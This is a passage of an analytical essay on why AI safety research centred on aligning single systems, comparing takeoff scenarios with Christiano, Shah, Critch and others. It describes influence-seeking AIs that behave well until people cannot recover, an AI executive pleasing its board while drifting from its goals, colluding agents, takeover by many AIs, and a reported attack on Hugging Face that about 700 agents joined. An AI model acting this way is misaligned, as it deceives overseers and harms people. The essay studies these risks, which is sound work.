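The takeoff explanation is about a *local* takeoff, so its defenders could say that people now expect a different kind of explosion, shared among several companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026), the most prominent recent statement of the forecast, leaves open whether the explosion would be local or shared. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Davidson and Graepel.

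They describe an explosion that could happen inside one company. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. If a researcher's daily work takes about 500,000 tokens, that is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, though this estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, so even 2 million would be an enormous increase.

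Each discovery makes the next one harder, so progress then accelerates only if *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1, and it fades if *r* is below 1. Chan and colleagues use estimates of *r* by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. Two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1. With the average of these estimates and no other bottleneck, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and AI then improves more than ten times as fast as at the start.

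The same figures can illustrate how acceleration affects a lead. Suppose two companies with equal hardware follow this path four months apart, about the lag that Epoch AI found between the best closed and open models. At the beginning, the leader's software is less than twice as good as its rival's. When the leader completes its ninth doubling, its software is about 24 times as good. But if the rival can copy each advance within two weeks, the leader's software will be only about twice as good at that point, because the last doubling takes about two weeks. So the same acceleration produces either a nearly local takeoff or a close race, depending on how quickly the rival can copy the leader's advances.

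These estimates are also difficult to apply to one company. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, so their figures describe a community whose members can read each other's work. A company that relied only on its own discoveries might progress more slowly than the estimates imply.

Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, but also note that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power. GovAI, the governance research centre where Chan works, adds in its summary that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. Several recommendations, such as agreements between countries to pace AI progress and methods for verifying them, make sense only if more than one actor matters when the explosion begins.

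Companies' reports about their own work also suggest that several could reach that point at around the same time. Anthropic says the share of its AI research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. OpenAI and Google also report using AI throughout their technical work. But such reports, like public test scores, might not reveal that one company had begun to pull ahead.

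Some strategists have stopped trying to settle in advance how takeoff will go. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a strategy from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization, that would keep the government's options open because so much about the next phase of takeoff is unknown. It includes investment in AI safety and ways to verify agreements. Following this advice would mean working on both single systems and institutions.

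Many of the people now warning about an intelligence explosion also want stronger institutions, which still counts against the simplest version of the takeoff explanation. But their reasoning has much in common with Hanson's account of foom. Chan and colleagues write that existing checks work "only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others", and Hanson had said much the same about lawsuits, boycotts and political coalitions. If those checks fail, the future depends on the leading AI's goals, or on its owner's goals if the AI does what its owner wants. Yudkowsky thought alignment was so hard that the AI's own goals deserved nearly all the attention, whereas Davidson and his co-authors take seriously the possibility that the AI will obey its owner, and plan for it.

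## Why did researchers who expected gradual progress keep working on single systems?

If the expectation of a fast, local takeoff caused the focus on single systems, people who rejected that expectation should also have lost interest in single systems. Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah are good test cases because both explained their views at length. Both thought a fast, local takeoff was unlikely, yet both spent years on how to make one AI do what its user wants.

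### Many systems failing together

Christiano described the dangers he expected in *What failure looks like* (2019), a year after his essay on takeoff speeds. His account has two parts, both set in a world that already uses AI widely. He rejected the stereotype in which one malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone else.

The first part is about measurement. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. An AI can test many messages to find the one most likely to make Bob vote for Alice. It can't learn this way to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the society he wants, because nobody can score the result. Christiano expected AI to widen the gap between how well people pursue goals they can measure and goals they can't. For example, police forces would aim for fewer complaints and a public that felt safe, and would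 eventually get both by hiding their failures and intimidating people. People would notice such problems and improve the measures at first, but the system would eventually become too complicated for them to follow. They might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because many of them would be getting richer.

The second part is about AIs that seek influence. Training searches through a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. An AI seeking influence for its own ends would score well, because performing well would help it gain influence. Christiano thought it very plausible that such AIs would appear by default. They would behave well as long as people could recover from a mass failure of automated systems. Once people could no longer recover, a war or a serious cyberattack might cause a few AIs to fail, and the disruption would make others fail too.

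Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure, which is so dangerous because many systems fail at once. Suppose a thousand automated systems each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten systems fail on a typical day, and a hundred almost never fail on the same day. If they all fail from the same cause, which has a 1% chance of occurring each day, all thousand fail together about once every hundred days, and none fail on the other days.

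Christiano expected a fast enough takeoff to look more like the stereotype, because there would be no time to deploy AI so widely. But he thought the basic problems would be "essentially the same" but would arise inside one laboratory.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he again described people losing control to a group of AIs. In his scenario, people delegate their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, which together are then much more powerful than people and can stop anyone who tries to take the work back.

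### One AI and one overseer

Christiano's technical work involves far fewer parties. In 2017, he and his colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person compare pairs of short video clips. The next year, they described a method called iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI answer those, and the next AI learns to give the combined answer directly. In December 2021, he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published a problem about an AI that guards a diamond its owner can see only through a camera. The problem is how to train the AI to report that someone has tampered with the picture. Amplification uses many copies of an AI, but they all help the same overseer, and none of this work includes a second owner with different aims.

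In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave another example, in which an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that no person can follow. The overseer can either approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and give up everything the AI could do that people don't understand.

In both parts of his 2019 account, developers can't reliably train an AI to do what they want. The police force's AI pursues a bad measure because nobody knows how to train it on the real goal. The influence-seeking AI survives training because its overseer can't tell it from a helpful one. If developers everywhere use similar training methods, they will reproduce these faults in thousands of systems, and a better method could remove them just as widely. A researcher can therefore study the faults in one system without modelling how many systems interact.

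This explains a lot, but Christiano described more structural risk than his technical work addressed. He wrote that institutions already favour what they can easily measure, and that AI would amplify this. He also thought influence-seeking could emerge from an economy of interacting agents as well as inside one computer. Even a training method that made AI perfectly obedient would not stop a company from telling it to maximize profit.

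In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano explained his work on alignment by pointing to how much was at stake. He guessed that failing to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, though he admitted that he had made up the number. He said that people working on the problem now could easily remove a big part of that loss.

Christiano's statements suggest that he was not working mainly for the case of a fast takeoff, though he still gave it about one chance in three. He wrote in 2019 that he would be scared even with several years of warning. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that some risk would remain if almost any single factor on his list were removed. He also agreed that people would understand AIs better if there were fewer of them and more human labour went into each. In his view, having many AIs made each one harder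 to align.

### What changes if there are many superintelligences

A 2017 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good they can, criticized researchers for neglecting futures with many AIs and called for more game theory and more work on institutions. A long reply that year, almost certainly by Christiano judging by its arguments, agreed that a single superintelligence was unlikely, but said this had little effect on the importance of alignment research or on the standard arguments for it.

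The essay's author answered that without a sudden winner, developers could build many AIs and weed out the bad ones, which would make most of MIRI's traditional research much less useful. He added that well-meaning groups can end up fighting because they fear each other, so a world of many AIs would need strong institutions. The reply was that an owner wants an AI to do as intended, however many other AIs exist, and that researchers should imagine each system working among masses of AIs built by people with different interests. It also included the concession that some projects to improve coordination might do more good than alignment research.

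So the researcher who doubted that a single AI would come to dominate wasn't claiming that only alignment mattered. He thought takeoff affected alignment research in one way, by changing how competitive an aligned AI had to be with unaligned ones. A single dominant AI has to be capable enough to stop rivals from appearing, and after that it doesn't matter if alignment slows it down. In a world of many AIs, the aligned ones must keep up with the unaligned ones, or institutions must hold the unaligned ones back.

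Even a small handicap for aligned AIs compounds over time. Suppose aligned and unaligned AIs start with equal resources, and the aligned ones grow by 45% a year while the others grow by 50%. The aligned AIs' share falls from half to about 42% after ten years and about 16% after fifty. Christiano therefore wanted alignment methods that reduced performance very little. His view of takeoff affected what he required of a single system, but he continued to study one system at a time.

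Andrew Critch also expected many AIs but chose a different subject. When he and Christiano discussed his 2021 scenarios of an automated economy, Christiano argued that keeping people alive takes so few resources that an AI would gain only a tiny advantage by ignoring them. Critch thought the advantage would be larger early on. If Christiano is right, aligned AIs can compete with the others, and alignment is most of the problem. But if the advantage is as large as Critch thought, competition could displace people even when many of the AIs are aligned, so somebody has to work on the competition itself. This disagreement, much more than takeoff speed, explains why the two men chose different research.

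### Shah's two gaps

By about 2020, Shah thought a jump in AI's abilities relatively unlikely and was unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk. But his research was about single systems. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), he and his colleagues at Berkeley showed how a robot could look at how people have left a room and learn what they want. If an unbroken vase is in the middle of the floor, people have probably taken care to walk around it, so the robot should too.

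He gave his reasons in his response to Adamczewski, where he distinguished the best AI's lead over the next best AI from the lead that AIs as a group have over people.

To illustrate these two gaps with numbers, suppose humanity has a power of 1 and there are a thousand AIs with a power of 10 each. Each AI has about 0.1% of the total power, so none can dominate, but together they are 10,000 times as powerful as humanity. If all of them have the wrong goals, people have almost no influence over what happens, whereas if 400 of them faithfully serve people, about 40% of the total power is used for what people want. Each AI's goals therefore matter in this scenario, even though no single AI decides the outcome.

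Gradual progress might still give people time to correct the early systems. Shah wasn't satisfied with this answer, because a fault in them could be obvious but hard to fix, and a weak AI might be "aligned enough" to be worth using anyway. He expected people to solve the problem eventually, but mostly out of a general faith in humanity, and he wanted a specific account of how they would do it.

He also said that he knew less about risks such as war, misuse and the erosion of values, and that his work didn't really address them, although they seemed to deserve more investigation.

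He later moved to Google DeepMind, and in 2025 he was the lead author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which assumes that AI will progress without large jumps. The paper lists structural risks as one of four kinds of danger but sets them aside because each tends to need its own solution, often requiring new norms or institutions that an AI developer is badly placed to provide. This argument is about who should do the work, and it would apply equally to a fast takeoff.

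Richard Ngo is a third case. He wrote a long introduction to AI risk in 2020, and in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* he told a reviewer that his arguments didn't depend much on whether takeoff lasted a month or a decade. Carlsmith is a fourth case. His worry about people losing power also applies when there are many AIs.

### Did the focus outlive its cause?

These cases rule out the simplest version of the takeoff explanation, that only people who expected a fast, local takeoff studied single systems. Nor did everyone who expected one study only single systems, since some of them, including researchers at MIRI, studied how AI programs could cooperate with each other. But there are still several possible accounts of how the field came to focus on single systems.

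Perhaps beliefs about takeoff never caused the focus on single systems. This seems right for Christiano and Shah as individuals. In *Three Impacts of Machine Intelligence*, a 2014 blog post, Christiano already worried that AIs throughout the economy would shape the future in place of human values. As far as the record shows, he never relied on a belief in a lone winner, so his case is a poor test of what happens when someone abandons that belief.

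It is harder to say the same of the whole field, since in 2001 Yudkowsky gave self-improvement as a reason for expecting one AI. A participant in the field's early discussions later recalled that people wanted to build a singleton partly because they thought a local intelligence explosion was likely, and partly because they feared a structural risk, that competition among many AIs would lead to unavoidably bad results.

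A second possibility is that the expectation of a lone winner started the focus on single systems, and researchers who no longer expected one kept using the questions, definitions and methods they had inherited from people who did. Christiano's own definition of alignment, an AI trying to do what its operator wants, involves one AI and one operator. A student who starts from that definition can work for years without having to ask what happens when two operators want different things.

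The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives some support to this view in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026). He writes that most discussion of AI, at least until recently, has assumed that one AI will control everything. Some writers derive this from foom, he says, while in many scenarios it is "just implicitly assumed". People who had inherited the conclusion without its argument would probably write this way. But the assumption is about whether one AI will end up in control, and Christiano and Shah reject it. Millidge's observation is therefore better evidence of how people imagine the future than of why they study one system at a time.

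Another possibility is that the focus on single systems has a justification that doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Christiano and Shah both give one in detail, so it is hard to dismiss their work as habit. This is compatible with the second possibility, since newcomers might inherit the question from researchers who expected a fast takeoff and keep working on it because Christiano's argument persuades them.

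Christiano and Shah had reasons to study alignment, but both thought that other risks also deserved work, so their reasons explain their own choices better than they explain why so few people studied anything else. Habit could explain more of the field's focus. So could the fact that AI companies employ many safety researchers and can change their own models more easily than they can change the world's institutions.

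### Looking for people who changed their minds

Asking people who entered the field after 2018 why they chose to work on single systems would help to separate these possibilities. Many of them learned about gradual takeoff from the beginning. Ngo's 2021 course for newcomers, for example, included *What failure looks like*. If they chose single systems because of arguments like Shah's, the focus has an independent justification in practice. If they mostly say that they went where the jobs, mentors and established problems were, inertia is the better explanation. Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of them.

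Funders' reasons would be useful too. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research, nearly all of which concern misbehaviour in a single model. A funder might choose those areas whatever takeoff speed it expected, so the list alone is weak evidence of its reasons. It would be much more informative to know how the choices would change if the funder became certain that takeoff would be slow and widely shared.

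The best evidence would be a researcher who stopped expecting a lone winner and changed subject for that reason. There are several near misses:

- **Millidge** leans weakly away from very rapid self-improvement, partly because it takes months to train each new model, and he has begun a series of posts on worlds with many AIs. But he presents the series as a continuation of his earlier writing, which already dealt with competition among AIs.
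- **Critch**, the former MIRI researcher, recalls that his first talk to Berkeley's computer scientists included a diagram of the Earth drifting out of the conditions in which people can live. He was therefore worried about the direction of the whole system early on, and doesn't describe a change of mind about takeoff.
- **Ngo** was working by 2025 on a theory of agents that are made up of smaller agents. His complaint was about the limits of expected utility theory, which supports the utility-theory explanation if it supports either.

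Some people did move from AI takeover to the danger that a few humans will use AI to seize power. When one of their colleagues asked around about why, one answer was that alignment had turned out to be more promising than some people had expected. MIRI, by contrast, had turned to policy because it had lost hope in alignment research. In both cases, people changed their priorities because they had changed their minds about how hard it is to align an AI, not about takeoff.

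## Must a single system be aligned first, whatever the speed of takeoff?

Christiano and Shah studied one AI at a time without expecting a lone winner. Their reasons suggest a general argument, which we can call the prerequisite argument:

1. However takeoff goes, very capable AIs will do much of the world's work for people, companies and governments.
2. An AI that doesn't do what its operator intends can cause serious harm, and the presence of other AIs doesn't reliably prevent it.
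3. Laws, treaties and bargains between operators work only if their AIs carry out what the operators agreed.
4. So a world of many AIs goes well only if each AI does what its operator intends. A world dominated by one AI needs the same of that one.

If this argument is right, then in every scenario people need to know how to align a single system. The third premise is probably the most persuasive. A treaty between two governments to limit military AI would achieve little if neither could make its own AI comply.

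Even if alignment is necessary for the world to go well, it may not be sufficient, since an obedient AI can help its owner rob everybody else. Being necessary also doesn't make alignment the most urgent problem, because that depends on what one more researcher would achieve by working on it.

### What ten more points would buy

Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers align their AIs and, if they do, a 90% chance that the AIs and their owners interact well enough to avoid catastrophe. If unaligned AIs always lead to catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. Raising the chance of alignment to 60% would bring this to 54%, while raising the chance of good interaction to 100% would bring it to only 50%.

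If alignment is 90% likely and good interaction is 50% likely, the ranking reverses. Raising the chance of alignment by ten points then adds five points to the chance of getting both, while raising the chance of good interaction by ten points adds nine. Alignment is equally necessary in both cases, but progress on it is worth more when the AIs are likely to interact well afterwards.

The ranking can also change if progress is easier on one problem than the other. In the original example, suppose a new researcher can raise the chance of alignment by a tenth of a point, because many people already work on it, or the chance of good interaction by half a point, because hardly anyone works on that. Working on alignment then raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.09 points, and working on interaction raises it by 0.25. So a person could accept the prerequisite argument and still sensibly work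 on something other than alignment.

The fourth premise may also be too strict, because a world with unaligned AIs might turn out well anyway. Let *p* be the chance of alignment, *q* the chance of a good outcome with it, and *r* the chance of a good outcome without it. The overall chance of a good outcome is *pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*. Each extra percentage point of alignment adds *q* − *r* points to that chance, and each extra point of good interaction adds *p* points. In the strict argument, *r* is zero. If *r* is 60% in the original example, ten extra points of alignment add only three points to the overall chance, while ten extra points of good interaction still add five.

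Takeoff affects all three numbers. After a local takeoff, nobody can restrain an unaligned AI, so *r* is close to zero. An aligned AI has no serious rivals, so *q* depends mostly on how its owner treats everyone else. Distributed growth raises *r*, because other AIs and institutions can resist, but it may lower *q*, because more owners can come into conflict. A fast takeoff probably lowers *p* and *r*, because people have less time to correct faults or respond to trouble. With distributed growth, it probably also lowers *q*, because owners have less time to make agreements, but in a local takeoff it may raise *q* slightly, because the leader and its rivals have less time to come into conflict. The values below are only illustrative.

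| Takeoff | *p* | *q* | *r* | Gain from ten points of alignment | Gain from ten points of good interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and local | 30% | 90% | 0% | 9 | 3 |
| Slow and local | 60% | 80% | 10% | 7 | 6 |
| Fast and distributed | 40% | 50% | 10% | 4 | 4 |
| Slow and distributed | 70% | 60% | 40% | 2 | 7 |

On these values, someone who moves from expecting a fast, local takeoff to expecting a slow, distributed one should also change priorities, as the takeoff explanation predicts. But this holds only if they think alignment is fairly likely in a slow takeoff. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky might put *p* at 5% and *r* at zero in every row. Even if *q* were only 50%, raising the chance of alignment by ten points would add five points to the chance of a good outcome, while raising the chance of good interaction by ten points would add half a point. Such a person has reason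 enough to focus on alignment because it is difficult, whatever kind of takeoff they expect.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra time, money or computing power needed to build a system safely, or the performance lost by doing so. Byrnes has argued that a low tax helps in either kind of takeoff. Perhaps every company would build safely if it added 1% to training time, but very few would if it took a hundred times the computing power and three more years of testing.

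In a local takeoff, the tax matters mainly because it delays a project's finish. Suppose a project takes 20 months and safety adds 10%, or two months. With a four-month lead, the project would still finish first, but with a seven-week lead it wouldn't.

With distributed growth, the running cost of alignment matters more, because aligned AIs have to compete with unaligned ones year after year. Governments can help by requiring every company to align its AIs, so that no company loses business by being careful. This is easier in a slow takeoff, which leaves time to pass laws and bring in other countries.

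The faster AI improves, the further a project falls behind when it pauses. If the power of AI doubles every month, a project that stops for two months falls behind by a factor of four. If it doubles once a year, the project falls behind by about 12%. So a person's view of takeoff should influence which alignment methods they try to develop, even if it doesn't influence whether they work on alignment. A method that needs five years of careful checking might be very useful in a slow takeoff with good laws and almost useless in a close race.

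### Can institutions manage imperfect systems?

Hanson would dispute the second and fourth premises because he thinks lawsuits, boycotts and governments can restrain organizations run by AI. He gives *r* in the formula a high value when growth is distributed.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of worlds with many AIs, draws an analogy with seL4, a small operating-system core that engineers used to protect autonomous machines in a hacking test run by DARPA, the American military research agency. Under seL4, each part of a system can reach only the memory and other parts that it has explicit permission to use. An attacker who breaks into one part gains little else, so the whole system can be hard to break even if its individual parts are not. The essay suggests that many specialized AIs, inside a system of checks and balances, could protect society in a similar way.

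The operating-system kernel seL4 can tolerate faulty components because its designers proved mathematically that it isolates them. A system can survive the failure of most of its components only if a few are very reliable. If AIs come to audit companies, guard data centres and enforce court orders, those AIs will need to do what their operators intend. Police, for example, could use AIs to restrain disobedient AIs only if their own AIs followed orders.

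Human officials could restrain AIs without the help of aligned ones, but only while they can keep up with the systems they supervise. Hanson's objection therefore seems to weaken the fourth premise without removing it. Enough AIs still have to be aligned, including most of those that restrain the others, though this may be far fewer than all of them.

### One or many people, one or many AIs

Critch and Krueger think of people as delegating tasks to AIs, and distinguish four cases by the number of each. They always put the number of humans first:

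- **Single/single:** one person has one AI run their office.
- **Single/multi:** one company runs a thousand AIs.
- **Multi/single:** several governments share control of one AI.
- **Multi/multi:** many companies each run many AIs.

Critch and Krueger noted that most technical research on catastrophic risk was about the single/single case, which involves one human and one AI system. An institution can count as the one human if its members agree closely enough for an AI to treat it as one. Critch and Krueger found the focus on this case understandable, because it is still hard to make an AI do what even one person wants.

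They didn't expect the single/single case to last, for reasons they called the multiplicity thesis. Once one person or group can delegate effectively to a powerful AI, outsiders will want a share of the control. Its creators may also disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed it. The creators can make money by selling copies, and rivals who see what the AI can do will try to build their own. A local takeoff might prevent copies and rival AIs, but many people would still want to control the one powerful AI.

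Critch and Krueger considered whether ordinary politics could cope with this. They cited the Montreal Protocol as a hopeful example. Countries signed that treaty, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Their counterexample was the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which competing automated trading systems contributed to a sudden collapse in the American stock market. They didn't predict which example AI would resemble, and recommended working out technical solutions to the multi/multi case in advance. The Montreal Protocol is encouraging only if takeoff is slow, because a response that took 14 years would come too late in a two-year takeoff.

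An agreement between governments may depend on alignment to work but take longer to negotiate than alignment takes to solve. If people start negotiating only after they have aligned a single system, they may finish too late.

### Could solving the one-to-one case make things worse?

Critch took the argument further in late 2020 in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which rated areas of AI research by how much they would help humanity survive. He gave low ratings to several areas that alignment researchers valued. For example, he thought progress in making AI reliable in unfamiliar situations would mostly help companies release it sooner. If companies release a system as soon as it is reliable enough to sell, better methods lead to an earlier release without making the released system any safer.

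He also worried that giving everyone an AI that faithfully served its user would make society too fast and complicated for people to manage or laws to regulate. In the original example, if alignment research raises *p* from 50% to 60% but earlier and wider release lowers *q* from 90% to 75%, the chance of a good outcome stays at 45%.

Christiano replied that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. If they release an AI when the combination is good enough, better methods will lead them to release AIs that are more reliable and perhaps slower. He also pointed out that alignment helps directly, because developers who can control what their AIs try to do are less likely to release AIs that try to do things nobody wants. He and Critch didn't settle how companies decide when to release, partly because much of the evidence is confidential. Both effects seem likely, and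 they disagree about how large each one is.

### Critch's automated economy

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* tells a story about automated companies. Software that helps managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other and build whatever they need. Regulators lose track of them, but people enjoy cheap goods and find it hard to show that anyone is doing harm. Eventually the companies use up farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

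Critch then changed the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too, regulators demand better reports, and countries with looser rules attract the companies. People die out in every version, so he blamed the pressure to compete and thought it mattered little which company or AI took which step. He compared this to a group that keeps walking to a restaurant even if one member wanders off. Aligning or shutting down one AI might likewise do little to change where an economy is heading. He also told a fast version, in which automated organizations start building factories across the Earth's surface in their second year.

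Critch wrote that giving AIs strong preferences against human extinction and reducing the pressure to compete were complementary and "arguably necessary". He therefore agreed with much of the argument that alignment is a prerequisite, and mainly disputed whether it was sufficient or most urgent.

Christiano thought the companies in the story were badly misaligned. He argued that an aligned company could automate, trade and expand just as fast, and then use its resources for its shareholders, who would presumably want breathable air. He asked Critch to explain what decisions would lead an aligned company to stop benefiting its shareholders.

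Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and can decline. In his example, a board meets its AI chief executive regularly to check that the AI is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board cancels more and more of them, even though the AI warns that it will serve the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop cancelling meetings, but none dares to stop alone. Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board happy day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

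They partly disagreed about how much "alignment" covers. If an aligned AI stays faithful for years, under competitive pressure and with little supervision, then alignment would probably prevent most of what goes wrong in Critch's story. But that prerequisite is much harder to meet than getting an AI to follow instructions, and fierce competition makes it harder still.

Christiano also put numbers on his claim that keeping people alive costs very little. He estimated that an owner who reinvests 95% of their income, while the average owner reinvests 99%, would lose about half their share of the world by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. They would still be about 5,000 times richer than at the start, and could easily afford to keep people alive. Critch replied that groups interested only in power would pull ahead because others would copy them or invest in them. When Christiano asked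 why such groups would do better in the first place, Critch gave no example that satisfied him. Christiano seems to have had the stronger argument, though his arithmetic assumes that owners keep their property.

Carl Shulman argued that aligned AIs would help governments stop dangerous competition. A few great powers control much of the world economy, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons far less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers honestly told them that competition was about to kill everyone, they would have the motive and the strength to stop it. He thought reasonably good one-to-one alignment would remove most of the risk. Critch was less confident. He put the chance that a race between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most.

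Another participant objected that loyal AIs might be bad at bargaining. Two countries could let their military AIs make automatic threats after the AIs sincerely advised that this was safe, and the threats could set off a war too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman replied that AIs powerful enough for this job should be able to forecast the danger. But leaders might trust an AI's military judgment because it was excellent at other things. An AI can share its operator's intentions exactly and still give terrible advice, so alignment alone can't guarantee that AIs will interact well.

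On urgency, Critch argued that technology companies would try hard to make their AIs do what they wanted whether or not anyone else helped. He thought a researcher new to the subject could therefore do more good by working on cooperation, but he wasn't asking people like Christiano to switch. Christiano answered that few people were working on alignment yet, that a field can't grow overnight, and that companies might settle for AIs that only appeared to do a good job. Critch also discusses which alignment problems industry will solve by itself in his Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*.

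Shah thought that greatly reducing either bad alignment or bad coordination would make stories like Critch's implausible. He guessed that technical researchers would do slightly more good by working on alignment, but he thought that their interest in the subject mattered more.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In 2025, Jan Kulveit, Krueger and colleagues raised a related objection in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, people lose much of their bargaining power, even if no AI ever turns against its operator. For example, a government funded by taxes on data centres rather than incomes doesn't have to worry about a general strike.

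Kulveit and colleagues also argued that losses in one part of society cause losses in others. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on changing laws or public opinion, which makes it harder for people to vote themselves a share of the wealth. Each AI might still be doing exactly what a company or ministry intends, so *q* in the formula could be low even if *p* were 100%.

A defender of the prerequisite argument could reply that citizens would have aligned AIs too, which could warn them early and help them organize. This would probably help, especially if progress were slow enough for people to act while they still had economic power. But companies and governments would also have aligned AIs, and usually many more of them. Alignment gives each operator more of what they want, and the outcome depends on how power is divided between operators. Slow progress also makes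 this worry more plausible in one respect, because people may give up their influence in steps that each seem too small to resist.

### What tests of single systems miss

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AIs into three kinds. AIs with the same goal may fail to coordinate, AIs with different goals may fight, and AIs that ought to compete or check each other may collude. A coordination failure could occur if one company's self-driving cars pull to the left for an ambulance and another's pull to the right. Each design could pass every test with other cars of the same design, yet the two together could still block the road.

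Tomašev and colleagues consider abilities as well as faults. They suggest that general intelligence may first appear in a network of narrower AIs that trade tasks and skills, even if no single AI in the network can do everything. A laboratory that tested each AI separately would find nothing very powerful. Tomašev and colleagues propose letting such AIs trade only inside controlled markets, with audits, reputation systems and limits on contact with the outside world.

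Critch and Krueger give an example of how this could happen by accident. One group runs a powerful AI that manages other machine-learning projects but lacks some crucial ability. A second group publishes an algorithm, the first group's AI gains the missing ability by learning from it, and people can then no longer stop that AI. Neither group built the dangerous system by itself, so neither would have tested it.

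These examples count against the prerequisite argument only if "a single system" means one model tested alone. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why that meaning may be too narrow. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. Suppose, for simplicity, that they were all copies of one model.

For some purposes, the copies are one system. They share any fault in the model, and developers can fix it in every copy by correcting the model once. But the copies didn't all act alike, since about 500 didn't join in. An agent's behavior depends on its task and on what it has read, including messages from other agents.

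A small fault can also matter much more in a large group. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of proposing an attack, and the others are inclined to follow once one does. A tester who runs one agent alone a hundred times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 1,200 agents acting independently, the chance that at least one proposes an attack is about 70% (1 − 0.999^1200). To cut this to 1%, developers would have to lower each agent's chance to about 1 in 120,000.

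In Critch and Krueger's scheme, this incident is a single/multi case, because all the agents belonged to one company. Better alignment of the underlying model might well have prevented it. The incident is a good reason to study AIs in groups, but it involved no rivalry between owners, so it gives little evidence about whether competition between companies or countries is the greater danger.

Critch and Krueger define an AI system as any collection of one or more automated decision-makers, whether or not they cooperate. By this definition, the 1,200 agents were one system, and OpenAI had to align the whole group. The prerequisite argument is more convincing when "system" is defined this broadly, but it then gives less support to the field's habit of training and testing one model at a time.
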